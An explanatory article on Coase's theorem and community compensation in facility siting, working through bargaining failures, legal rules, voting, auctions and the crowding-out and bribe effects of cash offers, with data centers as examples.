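# Coase's theorem and community compensation: when side payments settle siting conflicts, and why cash can look like a bribe

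## Externalities, side payments and Coase's theorem

According to Coase's theorem, when one person's activity harms another, the two will reach an efficient outcome by bargaining, whichever of them has the legal right to prevail, as long as that right is clear and bargaining costs nothing. The theorem is named after the British-born economist Ronald Coase and grew out of an article he published in 1960. Economists and lawyers have since applied it to many kinds of disputes, including those over where to put landfills, power lines, wind farms and, more recently, data centers.

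An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who has no part in the decision, as the hum of a data center's cooling fans falls on the people next door. The host community is the people who live where a facility stands or where a developer wants to put one. The developer can reduce the hum with a sound wall or quieter fans, which is called mitigation. Or the developer can leave the hum alone and offer a side payment, which is money or goods that one party gives another so that both prefer an outcome to the alternative. The $10,000 at issue in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, is one such offer. How large a side payment has to be depends on each resident's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would agree to bear the harm. Willingness to pay is the most that the same person would give to be rid of it. In simple versions of the theory, the two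 amounts are equal.

### Why useful facilities meet opposition

Suppose a power line would save a million electricity customers $50 each but cost the 500 households along its route $20,000 each in spoiled views and lower house prices. The gains total $50 million and the harms $10 million, so by ordinary accounting the line is worth building. But hardly anyone would spend an evening at a public hearing over $50, and nearly everyone would over $20,000, so the people who attend will mostly be from the 500 households.

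Moving the line does not help, because the new route has neighbors too. Michael O'Hare, a public policy scholar, argued in *Not On My Block You Don't* that unless someone compensates the local costs, opponents will block or stall a socially beneficial project at each possible site in turn, and it will fail altogether. *What's Fairness Got to Do with It* (Been 1993), a law review article on where polluting facilities end up, notes that new tax revenue, jobs, business for local suppliers and amenities from the developer are usually too small to offset a facility's costs to its host community.

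O'Hare proposed a reverse auction in which each community would name the payment it wanted for accepting the facility, and the one that asked for the least would get both the facility and the money. *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*, which he later wrote with Lawrence Bacow and Debra Sanderson, developed the idea, proposing that developers negotiate compensation with a new facility's near neighbors. Both proposals are based on the view that people oppose a facility because it leaves them worse off, and would stop if it did not. An economist trained in Coase's ideas would share that view, but the success of both proposals depends largely on whether it is correct.

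### Pigou's tax

Before Coase, the textbook answer to an externality was a tax. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to everybody. The two differ when the investor's business does some "uncharged disservice" to outsiders who have no practical way to claim compensation. In one of his examples, a siting conflict, the owner of a plot in a residential quarter builds a factory that ruins much of the amenity of the surrounding plots. Owners who count their profits but not their neighbors' losses will build factories whose total costs exceed their benefits.

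Pigou did not expect contracts to solve this problem, since the people harmed have no contract with the factory owner to amend. He thought the state could solve it by subsidizing activities that benefit outsiders and taxing those that harm them. He also thought towns needed an authority to control what people build and where, because no "invisible hand" would turn separate decisions about the parts into a good arrangement of the whole. Pigou gave little detail on the size of the tax. Later economists settled on a tax equal to the damage, which leads the factory owner to weigh the neighbors' losses as if they were the owner's own.

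### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected to economists asking how to restrain A when A harms B, because restraining A also harms A. "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm," he wrote, and identifying it requires knowing what each side stands to lose. When stray cattle eat a farmer's crops, for example, society must choose between more meat and more crops, and the damage would not occur without both the cattle and the crops.

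Coase called this the reciprocal nature of the problem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, a history of the idea, suggests that it may be the most controversial point in the article. A family that has lived on the same road for thirty years would understandably object to being told that it is half the cause of its own sleepless nights. Coase was making a claim about costs, since a rule that protects the family imposes a cost on someone, and not about blame, which would be absurd.

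Coase then worked through the cattle example in numbers. One steer destroys a ton of crops a year, two destroy three tons and three destroy six. Crops sell for a dollar a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher liable, he pays the farmer $3 for keeping it. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, the third steer costs the rancher $3 on top of its feed, and he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than that total. The herd is therefore the same size under both laws.

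Sometimes the cheapest solution is for the victim to move out of the way. Suppose the farmer makes a $2 annual profit on a tract where the cattle do $3 of damage, for which the rancher is liable. Both men gain if the rancher pays the farmer between $2 and $3 a year to leave the tract unplanted. The amount depends on how shrewdly each bargains. Coase pointed out, of a similar deal, that the amount affects the two parties' wealth but not how the land is used.

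Coase's best-known real case is *Sturges v. Bridgman*, an English decision of 1879. A London confectioner had used noisy mortars for decades. The doctor next door then built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen wall and found that he could not hear his patients' chests over the noise. The court ordered the machinery to stop. Coase thought the judges had decided only who would have to pay, though they believed they were deciding how people would use the neighborhood. If the mortars added more to the confectioner's income than they took from the doctor's, the confectioner could pay the doctor to accept the noise, perhaps the amount the doctor would need to build a sound-deadening wall. If the confectioner had won, the doctor would have had to pay him to stop, and would have done so only if silence was worth more to him than the mortars were to the confectioner.

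Coase also made a more technical objection to the tax. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, a filter costs $90, and the people nearby could avoid the smoke for $40 by moving or taking precautions. Faced with a $100 tax, the owner fits the filter, so society spends $90 on a problem it could have solved for $40. The tax also gives newcomers no reason to stay away, although each new household near the chimney adds to the damage and so to the factory's tax bill. Medema, however, lists several historians who think Coase's account of Pigou was not wholly accurate.

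### The theorem, and who named it

Coase's article proceeds by examples and does not set out a theorem; later readers abstracted it, as Cooter (1982) observed in *The Cost of Coase*. Coase comes closest to stating it when he writes, in effect, that if the pricing system works without cost, the final result maximizes the value of production and is "independent of the legal position."

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, named the theorem. In 1959 the Chicago economists thought Coase had made a mistake, and he went to defend himself at the house of Aaron Director, who edited the journal that was about to publish him. Stigler recalled that twenty people voted against Coase at the start of the evening and none at the end. According to Medema there was no vote, though Coase allowed that the story caught the flavor of the evening. Uneasy Money's *Stigler Confirms that Wicksteed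 Did Indeed Discover the Coase Theorem* (2019) reproduces a passage in which Stigler wrote, "I christened the proposition the 'Coase Theorem.'" He did so in the 1966 edition of his textbook, which states the theorem as the claim that private and social costs will be equal under perfect competition, without mentioning bargaining or legal rights. Dozens of other versions followed, many of them inconsistent with one another.

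Medema clears up the confusion by separating two claims, both of which Coase made. The efficiency claim is that the parties will reach an outcome where no change could make one of them better off without hurting the other. The stronger invariance claim is that they will reach the same outcome whoever held the right at first, with the same number of steers, for example, or the same data center with the same wall around it.

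In Medema's restatement, the efficiency claim requires rational parties, zero transaction costs and a clear entitlement, meaning the legal right at stake, such as the right to build or the right to stop a building. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the people concerned, learning what they want, and making and enforcing an agreement. After reviewing sixty years of attempted disproofs, Medema concludes that "zero" has to include the parties having full information about one another. The invariance claim also requires that people's satisfaction rise with their private spending in a straight line, at the same rate for everyone, so that moving a dollar from one household to another never changes which outcome is best overall. It also requires that nobody be too poor to back a strong preference with money.

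Coase was more interested in what happens when transactions are costly. The bargaining result fills 14 of the article's 44 pages, and most of the rest concerns that case. To make a deal, people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping it. Coase mentioned how hard it is to specify the amount and kind of noise that someone may make. When these costs exceed the gain from a deal, people don't make one, and the right stays where the law first assigned it. The choice is then among imperfect arrangements. A single owner might buy all the affected land and balance the harms internally. A government might regulate, which Coase, who was generally skeptical of regulation, thought most likely to help where many people are involved, as with smoke. Or everyone might put up with the harm. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*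 (1991), Coase called the theorem "infamous" and described it as a "stepping stone" to the study of economies where transactions are costly.

### A data center and 1,000 homes

A hypothetical case illustrates the theorem and its limits. A data center is worth $60 million to its developer but would harm 1,000 nearby homes by $20,000 each, or $20 million in total. For $8 million, the developer could add sound walls and quieter equipment that would cut the harm by $15 million, to $5 million.

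If nobody builds, nobody gains or loses. If the developer builds without mitigation, the total gain is $60 million less $20 million of harm, or $40 million. With mitigation, it is $60 million less the $8 million cost of mitigation and the remaining $5 million of harm, or $47 million, so building with mitigation is the efficient outcome.

Suppose first that the residents can veto the project, so the developer must buy their consent. Without mitigation, that would cost at least $20 million. With mitigation, it would cost $8 million for the walls and at least $5 million for the harm that remains, so the developer mitigates. The residents will accept no less than $5 million, and the developer will pay them no more than $52 million, because beyond that the project loses money. Any payment in between leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without the project.

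Now suppose the developer may build freely. It has no reason to spend $8 million on walls to protect its neighbors' sleep. But the walls are worth $15 million to the residents, who can pay for them. The payment would fall between $8 million, the least the developer will take, and $15 million, the most the residents will give. Paying the developer to stay away instead would cost the residents at least $60 million to avoid $20 million of harm.

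The developer puts up the same building with the same walls under both rules. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, relative to having no data center. It also includes two other rules that leave the developer free to build. Under one, the developer owes the residents damages for any remaining harm, and under the other, it pays a Pigouvian tax equal to that harm. In either case the developer would install the walls on its own, because spending $8 million on them saves $15 million in damages or tax.

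| Legal rule | Payment | Developer | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents can veto | Developer pays residents 5 to 52 | 0 to +47 | 0 to +47 |
| Developer may build freely | Residents pay developer 8 to 15 | +60 to +67 | −20 to −13 |
| Developer owes damages | Developer pays residents 5 | +47 | 0 |
| Tax equal to the harm | Developer pays government 5 | +47 | −5 |

Each row adds up to $47 million, counting the government's $5 million in the last one, but the division differs. If the two sides split the gains from their bargain evenly, each household ends up $23,500 ahead when residents hold the veto and $16,500 behind when the developer may build freely. That is a difference of $40,000 per household, although what stands on the site is the same in both cases.

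When transactions are costly, the initial assignment of the right also affects what gets built. If the developer may build freely, a bargain over the walls creates only $7 million of value, or $7,000 a home. If getting 1,000 households to agree on a price and collecting the money costs more than that, the data center opens without walls and the $7 million is wasted. If residents hold a veto, a failed negotiation means no data center and a waste of $47 million. Measured by total value, failure is therefore worse under the veto in this example, but that result depends on the numbers. Had the harm been $80 million with no way to reduce it, a veto would have produced the right outcome without any negotiation. With the developer free to build, 1,000 people would have had to act together to pay it not to, which would have been difficult because some would hope to let their neighbors pay and others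 would hold out for more.

Invariance can easily fail even when bargaining costs nothing. The example assumes that residents would pay as much to avoid the harm as they would accept to put up with it. But a household that would pay at most $15,000 for quiet, perhaps because it has no more to spend, might refuse $50,000 to give up quiet that it already has. If residents would need more than $52,000 a home on average to accept the remaining noise, the veto produces no deal and no data center, while freedom to build produces a data center. Both results are efficient in the economist's sense, as neither leaves a trade that both sides would want. Medema reports several explanations for such gaps, among them that quiet has few substitutes and that people value a thing more once it is theirs. Coase later dismissed the related effect of income on what people will pay as normally too small to matter.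 That may be fair for a rancher and a farmer bargaining over a few tons of grain, but it is much less convincing for a family whose house is most of what it owns.

In the second row of the table, where residents must pay for relief, a developer gains by threatening something worse than it means to build. Coase conceded that a rancher might enlarge his herd to extract a bigger payment, but treated this as maneuvering before an agreement. The economist Stanislaw Wellisz, whom Medema quotes, was more concerned, joking in 1964 that under such a rule any activity can turn a profit if it is "sufficiently annoying to someone else."

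The theorem does not establish who ought to pay whom, so it cannot show which row of the table is right. A rule under which 1,000 households pay a company $15 million for a wall is as efficient as one under which the company pays them $52 million. Coase set "questions of equity" aside in a parenthesis, and near the end of the article he endorsed the economist Frank Knight's view that problems of welfare economics ultimately become problems of "aesthetics and morals." The theorem also leaves open whether the right is for sale at all. In Coase's examples, people trade things that plainly belong to someone who may sell them, such as a strip of farmland or a doctor's quiet. A host community's veto is often a vote or an official's signature on a permit, and people who would readily sell farmland may believe that nobody should sell those at any price.

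## Why a bargain with a whole community is harder than one between two neighbors

The rancher and the farmer in Coase's example have only each other to bargain with, and both can count steers and tons of grain. A developer who wants a town's consent has to bargain with hundreds of households. Only the people in each household know how much the noise would bother them, and they often have good reason not to tell the truth about it.

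### When each side hides its price

Even two neighbors can miss a good deal if neither knows what the other would settle for. Suppose a developer needs one homeowner's consent. The homeowner's loss and the developer's gain could each be anything from $0 to $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own figure. They agree to write down a price at the same time. If the developer's price is higher than the homeowner's, the developer pays the midpoint and the project goes ahead. Otherwise, it is off.

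A homeowner has reason to ask for more than her true loss, because a slightly higher price gets her slightly more whenever the deal goes through. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, give strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. A homeowner who would lose $30,000 asks for $45,000, and a developer who would gain $50,000 offers about $41,700. The deal fails, although it would have left them $20,000 to share. With these strategies, the two trade only if the developer's gain exceeds the homeowner's loss by at least $25,000.

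No other procedure would do better on average in this example. The general theorem is that when the possible losses and gains overlap, no procedure can produce a deal in every case where one is worthwhile, unless it forces someone to take part or an outsider subsidizes it. A homeowner with a small loss can claim a large one, and a developer can understate the gain. To make honesty worthwhile, a procedure has to pay both of them extra, and those payments add up to more than the trade is worth. In the example, the subsidy would have to be about $16,700.

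Failed bargaining between two people does limited damage, however. In the example, 7 out of 16 worthwhile deals fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides still capture about 84 percent of the possible value. The problem disappears if everyone knows that the developer's gain exceeds any loss the homeowner could have, because a fixed price between the two amounts suits both sides. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible when people's valuations depend on their wealth. Myerson and Satterthwaite had assumed that they do not.

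### Hold-outs and free riders

Bargaining does much worse when many people must all agree. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes a town that wants to build a park on land that 1,000 people own in separate parcels. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, for a total of $8 million, and the townspeople would pay up to $10 million. An owner who guesses the town's limit has a reason to hold out for more than $10,000, which is an equal share of it. If enough owners do this, the total price exceeds $10 million and the town doesn't get its park.

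A bargain can also fail when nobody is greedy, if the developer cannot tell who would lose most. Suppose a project is worth $30 million and would impose losses on 1,000 households, spread evenly between $0 and $40,000, for a total of about $20 million. Any one household can block the project by refusing. If the developer offers each household $30,000, the most the project can support, each has a three-in-four chance of accepting, but the chance that all 1,000 accept is practically zero. Even an offer of $39,900 has only about an 8 percent chance of being accepted by everyone, and it would cost nearly $40 million.

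The developer could ask each household to name its own loss and pay that. But a household that adds $10,000 to its claim collects $10,000 more if the project goes ahead, and its claim hardly affects whether the total stays under $30 million. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved that if everyone must agree and each person's valuation is private and unrelated to the others', the chance of agreeing to an efficient project falls toward zero as the number of people grows. This can happen even when everybody knows that the project is worth building.

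When the developer may build freely and residents have to pay for relief, residents are tempted instead to understate the harm. In the earlier data center example, sound walls cost $8 million and were worth $15,000 to each of 1,000 homes, so $8,000 from each home would pay for them. A household that thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its own contribution will decide the matter gains $150 on average by paying $8,000. It does better to say that it doesn't mind the noise and let the neighbors pay, which is called free riding. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that the problem gets worse as the number of households grows, because each contribution matters less but costs the household just as much.

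Neeman's remedy is to divide the right. Suppose the law lets a data center make noise up to some middle level. Residents must pay if they want less, and the developer must pay if it wants more. The temptations to exaggerate and to understate then work against each other, and voluntary bargaining can be efficient if the level is well chosen. If any level works, a range of levels does, so lawmakers don't have to find an exact one. If none works, an arbitrator has to push some people into a settlement slightly against their interests. This approach suits noise, which comes in degrees, better than it suits a decision on whether to build at all.

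Neighbors hear the same fans, so their losses are likely to be correlated. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, showed that in such cases a mediator can check some residents' reports against others', and bargaining can be efficient even in a large group. But the least costly scheme that achieves this pays residents with high losses only if every resident reports a high loss, and a town seems unlikely to agree to that.

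### Promises over decades and neighbors over the line

Coase's farmer can see each year whether the rancher has kept the bargain, and can respond. A town that approves a data center gives up its strongest leverage when it issues the permit, while the noise and the payments may go on for thirty years. In that time the developer could sell the site or go bankrupt. If the developer pays everything at the start, the risk moves to the developer, which then has to trust the town not to tighten the rules once the building is up.

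Distrust can make compensation much more expensive. With interest at 5 percent, a promise of $1,000 a year for 30 years is worth about $15,400 today to a household that is sure of being paid. If the household sees a 5 percent chance each year that the payments will stop for good, the promise is worth about $9,000, and the developer would have to promise $1,700 a year to make up the difference. Mitchell and Carson (1986), in *Property Rights, Protest, and the Siting of Hazardous Waste Facilities*, expected doubts about enforcement to raise the price of consent in this way, and suggested that a developer could lower it by letting an outside body, such as an environmental group, monitor the site.

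Some of the people harmed may also be left out of the bargaining. Suppose a data center is worth $15 million and would cost 1,000 homes $20,000 each, but only 500 of those homes are inside the town line. The town's residents would accept anything over $10 million, so a deal is possible even though the total harm is $20 million. That deal could benefit everyone who takes part and still leave everyone together $5 million worse off.

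The area affected by a feared facility can be very large. Mitchell and Carson describe a national survey that asked how far away various buildings would have to be for people to accept them without protesting or moving. Over half accepted a ten-story office building a mile away. A majority accepted an ordinary industrial plant at about 9 miles and a hazardous waste site only at about 50 miles, a radius that includes many towns besides the host community.

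### Three ways to protect a right

Calabresi and Melamed's article is best known for distinguishing three ways the law can protect an entitlement once it has decided who holds it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it by paying a value that a court or agency sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it. All three can apply to the same house. A property rule covers ordinary sales, a liability rule applies when the government takes the house for a road, and the owner cannot validly sell it while drunk.

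Nobody clearly owns the right to a siting permit, so it is hard to say which rule covers it. Mitchell and Carson made this point about hazardous waste sites. Companies could no longer build where they liked. Residents could cause long delays through hearings and lawsuits, and towns could refuse permits under their zoning powers, but with a few exceptions towns had no legal right to ask for large sums in exchange for a permit.

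If each household had a right to refuse a project, protected by a property rule, the hold-out problem would block nearly every project. If the town held that right instead, the developer would have one seller to deal with, but residents could exercise the right only through their officials or a vote. The officials may live miles from the fans, and the households next door may be a small minority of the voters.

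Under a liability rule, a state board could approve the data center over local objections and make the developer pay each household its assessed loss, so no household could hold out. Calabresi and Melamed think preventing hold-outs is the usual reason for such rules, but they acknowledge that owners will sometimes be underpaid. If a landowner says his tract is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbors sold identical ones for $10,000, officials cannot tell whether he is bluffing or loves the place, so they pay the market price. Residents may also dislike losing the power to refuse. Massachusetts passed a siting law that relied on negotiated compensation, with binding arbitration if talks failed. It had not produced a single facility when Mitchell and Carson wrote, and they suspected that compensation does not work unless the community has a final veto.

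If the permit were inalienable, nobody could trade it for money. Some existing law comes close to this, as a later section explains. Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons why such a ban can be efficient. A sale may injure many third parties who could never organize to stop it, such as the people in the 500 homes over the town line. Some harms, including harms to future generations, may have no price that people would accept as objective. But Calabresi and Melamed warn that a ban also redistributes wealth. A rule that keeps a chemical factory's waste out of a town's water may preserve a beautiful resort for the very rich and put the townspeople out of work.

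### A payment put to the vote

Mitchell and Carson proposed giving the community the right to refuse a project and letting it sell that right by referendum. The developer would write a package of payments and guarantees into the ballot question, and the state would require the town to hold the vote. No single household could block the project, and the town would have less reason to be stubborn because it could say no. Mitchell and Carson preferred a two-thirds majority to a simple one because it would make the project more likely to leave everyone better off.

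A majority can still approve a project that does more harm than good. Suppose a data center is worth $18 million to its developer but would do $20 million of harm to 1,000 homes, and most of that harm falls on the 100 homes closest to the site. If the developer offers every home $12,000, that is more than the average harm to the other 900, so a majority could vote yes.

| Homes | Loss per home | Payment per home | Net result per home | Net result for the group |
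|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 farther away | $10,000 | $12,000 | +$2,000 | +$1.8 million |
| 100 next to the site | $110,000 | $12,000 | −$98,000 | −$9.8 million |

If people vote according to their own gains and losses, the offer wins by 900 votes to 100, which is also enough for a two-thirds majority. The developer pays $12 million and keeps $6 million. The residents together lose $8 million after compensation, so the project leaves society $2 million poorer. The vote depends on the typical household's loss, $10,000, but whether the project is worth building depends on the average loss, which is $20,000 because the 100 homes lose far more.

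A vote can also block a worthwhile project. Suppose 600 homes would lose $30,000 each, the other 400 would lose nothing, and the project is worth $25 million. The total harm is $18 million, less than the project's value. But if every home gets the same payment, it must exceed $30,000 to win a majority, and paying that to 1,000 homes would cost over $30 million, so the developer gives up.

### Graded payments and price guarantees

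The obvious remedy is to pay people according to what they lose. In the $18 million example, the developer would have to pay slightly over $10,000 to each of the 900 homes and slightly over $110,000 to each of the 100. The total would exceed $20 million, so the developer would rightly drop the project. In the $25 million example, it would pay the 600 affected homes a total of slightly over $18 million and build.

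This works only if someone other than the developer sets the grades. If the developer could choose whom to pay, it would offer $10,100 to 501 of the homes farther away and nothing to anyone else, and win a simple majority for about $5 million. If residents report their own losses, they will again be tempted to exaggerate. Distance and noise readings are much harder to fake, but they miss a good deal, since two families at the same distance may differ greatly in how well they sleep.

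Another way to vary the payments is a property-value guarantee, in which the developer promises to pay the difference if a home sells for less than it would have without the facility. Homeowners don't have to state their losses, because the loss is calculated from the sale price, and the largest payments go to the owners whose homes lose the most value.

But a guarantee covers only the part of the loss that lowers a home's sale price. Suppose that part is three quarters of each loss in the $18 million example. If every home eventually sold, the guarantee would cost the developer $15 million. The 900 households would each still be $2,500 short, so the developer adds $2,600 in cash for every home and wins the vote with $400,000 to spare. The 100 closest households do much better, losing $24,900 each instead of $98,000, but the project still should not go ahead. Renters and owners who never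 sell would collect nothing from the guarantee. A seller with a guarantee also has little reason to bargain for a good price, and the two sides can argue for years about what the house would have been worth without the project. *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities* (Minehart and Neeman, 2002) reports that in a survey of Massachusetts towns, safety inspections and groundwater protection won over more opponents than price guarantees or cash did.

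### Siting auctions

Siting auctions address a different problem, finding the community that would mind the facility least. If the lowest bidder receives what it asked for, a town that would accept $50,000 but expects every other town to ask for at least $100,000 will ask for $99,999. According to Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick (1985), in *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities*, O'Hare recognized this problem and suggested paying the winner the second-lowest bid, so that a town could not raise its payment by raising its own bid, but he did not develop a formal model. In the auction proposed by Kunreuther and Kleindorfer (1986) in *A Sealed-Bid Auction Mechanism for Siting Noxious Facilities*, the lowest bidder hosts the facility and receives its own bid, while every other community pays a share of what it bid, so a town that asks for too much risks paying more if the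 facility goes elsewhere.

The 1985 paper by Kunreuther and colleagues gives an example in which hosting a facility would cost three communities $8, $5 and $8, and having it elsewhere would be worth $4, $4 and $7 to them (the units could as well be millions). The lowest bidder hosts the facility and receives its bid, while each of the others pays half its own bid. Kunreuther and colleagues assume that each community chooses the bid that makes its worst outcome as good as possible. For the second community, that bid is $6. It gains $1 if it hosts, because it receives $6 for a $5 loss, and $1 if it doesn't, because it pays $3 for something worth $4. The other two bid $8 and $10, so the facility goes to the community that minds it least, and no community ends up worse off than without a facility.

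The bids exceed the true losses, but they put the communities in the right order. The auction also collects $9 and pays out only $6, and the organizers cannot return the remaining $3 without changing how communities bid. If the communities know one another's losses, the middle one can raise its bid to $7.99 and still win.

Minehart and Neeman designed an auction with no money left over. The lowest bidder still hosts, but the communities jointly pay it the second-lowest bid, each contributing in proportion to the waste it produces. Towns now have some reason to bid too low, since a lower bid can reduce what they pay if another town hosts, but the risk of having to host for too little money limits how low they bid. If no bid is more than 15 percent below the town's true loss, the chosen site's cost is at most about 18 percent above the lowest.

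Poor communities may bid low because they need the money and the jobs, so an efficient auction could send them one facility after another. Minehart and Neeman suggest counting each dollar a poor community bids as more than a dollar, which spreads facilities more evenly with some loss of efficiency. Governments have seldom tried these auctions. The auctions suit a waste plant, which a group of neighboring towns needs and can pay for together, better than a data center, whose customers may live anywhere.

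Kunreuther and colleagues also set aside disagreements within a community, but someone has to decide on the town's single bid. In the voting example, officials who ask what would satisfy a majority of the 1,000 homes would bid a little over $10 million for a facility that costs residents $20 million, because most of the harm falls on a few people. The facility could then go to this town instead of one whose residents would lose only $15 million.

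They also assumed that the harm stops at the host community's border. *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* drops that assumption. Each community has a cost, known only to itself, for every possible site and not only its own. Under reasonable conditions, a procedure exists that is efficient, voluntary and self-financing. But the payments needed to get communities to report their costs truthfully often conflict with what people think is fair compensation for environmental harm.

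## Why an offer of money can lower support

In some surveys, offering compensation lowers support for a project. Support for a nuclear waste repository fell by half among Swiss residents when the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee mentioned compensation, though other surveys have found that offers raise support. The bargaining problems above cannot explain such a fall, because they all assume that a payment makes a project more attractive to the person who receives it. Under that assumption, an offer might be too small or go to the wrong households, but it could not reduce support. There are at least six explanations for the fall, and they imply different advice for a developer.

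### A model with a moral motive

Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, restate a model from Frey and Oberholzer-Gee. A resident decides how much support, s, to give a proposed power line. Support could mean a yes vote, an evening at a hearing or an effort to persuade the neighbors. The resident picks the s that makes this sum as large as possible:

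u(s) = p(s)[b − e + r] + m(s, r) − c(s)

- u(s) is the resident's overall satisfaction.
- p(s) is the probability that the line goes ahead. It rises with s, but by less and less.
- b is the resident's benefit from the line, e is the harm it does to the resident, and r is the payment, which arrives only if the line goes ahead.
- m(s, r) is intrinsic motivation, the satisfaction of supporting the line for its own sake, perhaps because the country needs it. The payment may change it.
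- c(s) is the cost of giving support, in time and effort. It rises faster and faster with s.

At the best level of support, a little more would bring exactly as much as it costs:

p_s[b − e + r] + m_s − c_s = 0

A subscript stands for a rate of change, so p_s is how much a little extra support improves the line's chances, and m_s is the extra moral satisfaction it brings. Now let the payment rise slightly. Support has to adjust until the equation holds again, and differentiating with respect to r gives

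p_s + m_sr + (p_ss[b − e + r] + m_ss − c_ss) ds/dr = 0

ds/dr = (p_s + m_sr) / (c_ss − m_ss − p_ss[b − e + r])

The denominator is positive if the payment leaves the resident better off with the line than without it, because p_ss and m_ss are negative and c_ss is positive. So the payment raises support if p_s + m_sr is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative.

The first term, p_s, is the ordinary monetary incentive. The resident gets paid only if the line goes ahead, so she has a reason to support it. The other term, m_sr, is the payment's effect on the satisfaction of helping. Support falls when the payment reduces that satisfaction by more than it adds in expected money. Suppose speaking at a hearing raises the line's chances by one percentage point, and a resident gets $30 worth of satisfaction from speaking up for something the country needs. If any payment destroys that satisfaction,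 an offer of $1,000 adds $10 to the value of speaking and takes away $30. The offer has to exceed $3,000 to give her more reason to speak than she had without it. A resident who dislikes the payment equally whether or not she speaks has no less reason to speak than before.

### Feeling bought, and losing a reason to help

The bribe effect could make m_sr negative. A resident who votes yes with $5,000 attached may feel bought, or may expect the neighbors to think so. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) argue in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that a reward creates doubt about why someone did a good deed, so the deed earns less respect, including self-respect. A secret ballot hides the vote from the neighbors, but the voter may still lose self-respect. A larger payment may lower support further, at least until it is big enough to outweigh the embarrassment. The bribe effect requires only that the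 payment feel like a bribe; the next section covers the ethical question of whether it is one.

Whether compensation feels like a bribe depends on who offers it. In *Community compensation in the context of Carbon Capture and Storage*, Boomsma, ter Mors and colleagues (2020) review research on projects that store carbon dioxide underground and on similar facilities. In Teesside, in northern England, where industry and the community shared a long history, people trusted companies to manage such a project. In Lancashire, where they had no such history, people were skeptical of any industrial plan and saw offers of compensation as bribes.

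Making the payment a legal duty might remove the suspicion of bribery, because a developer obeying a rule is not trying to win anyone over. Walker, Russel and Kurz (2017), in *Community benefits or community bribes?*, tested this on households in an English seaside district, most of whom read that some people regarded a wind farm's community payments as bribes. Support was higher among people who read that the payments were a policy requirement than among those who read nothing about payments. Describing the payments as voluntary made no clear difference. The requirement worked by raising the benefit people expected, possibly because they trusted a legal duty to produce the money, rather than by making them feel less bribed. The result is tentative because only 229 of 1,750 households gave usable answers.

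Crowding out, by contrast, affects people who already had a public-spirited reason to say yes. Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued in 1970 that paying for blood would undermine the values that lead people to donate it, though he had little evidence. Psychologists provided some, including Edward Deci, who found that students paid to work on an interesting puzzle played with it less in their free time afterward than unpaid students did.

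Frey and Jegen (2000) argue in *Motivation Crowding Theory* that people lose motivation when a reward feels like control and gain it when the reward feels supportive. A check that depends on a yes vote sounds like control, while a fund that residents run themselves might feel like support. Some psychologists had dismissed this loss of motivation as largely a myth. Frey and Jegen side with a later review of 97 experimental results, which found a reliable effect for interesting tasks. According to the review, the critics had omitted nearly a fifth of the relevant studies and wrongly included dull tasks, where people had no motivation to lose.

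Residents might accept a waste repository or a power line because the country needs it, and a payment could weaken that sense of duty. People who live next to a data center that serves distant customers may never have felt such a duty, so, as with dull tasks, crowding out should cause little or no fall in support.

Once the motive is gone, only money affects support, and larger payments raise it. Simora and colleagues allow for this by dropping the motive, m, from their model when the payment passes some unknown threshold. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini similarly found in an experiment that paying people to answer IQ questions worsened their performance unless the rate was high enough.

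Simora and colleagues expected payments to whole communities to avoid crowding out, because German law requires communities to spend the money on conservation, so no household gets richer. They also expected the payments to raise support. But in their equation, a payment that leaves r at zero for each household can raise support only if residents value the conservation itself.

### An offer as bad news

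Deci's students may have reasoned that nobody pays people to do something enjoyable. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, developed this idea into a theory of rewards for workers and children, and they mention the Swiss survey among the cases where rewards seem to backfire. In their model, one person knows how unpleasant a task is and offers a reward to another who knows less. If the task is bad, the first person worries that the other has already heard so, and offers more. The other understands this and treats a large reward as bad news. In a siting conflict, residents would take the offer as a sign that the facility is harmful.

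Suppose a data center's tax revenue is worth $8,000 to each household, and its noise will do either $2,000 or $12,000 of harm to each. Residents think the two amounts are equally likely, so they expect $7,000 of harm and are inclined to vote yes. Then the developer offers each household $3,000. If residents conclude that only a developer with loud equipment would pay, they expect $12,000 of harm and $11,000 of benefits, and vote no.

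In the formal model, expected harm e now rises with the offer r, and the numerator becomes p_s(1 − e_r) + m_sr, where e_r is the increase in expected harm per extra dollar offered. Even if moral motives don't change, support falls when an extra dollar raises expected harm by more than a dollar.

A developer who foresaw this would offer nothing. Bénabou and Tirole therefore predict that when both sides anticipate each other correctly, a larger reward initially persuades more people to do a task, even though it reveals that the task is worse. People become less willing later, when the payments stop or someone asks for a similar favor. If an offer lowers support at once, either the developer has misjudged the residents or the residents have read too much into the offer.

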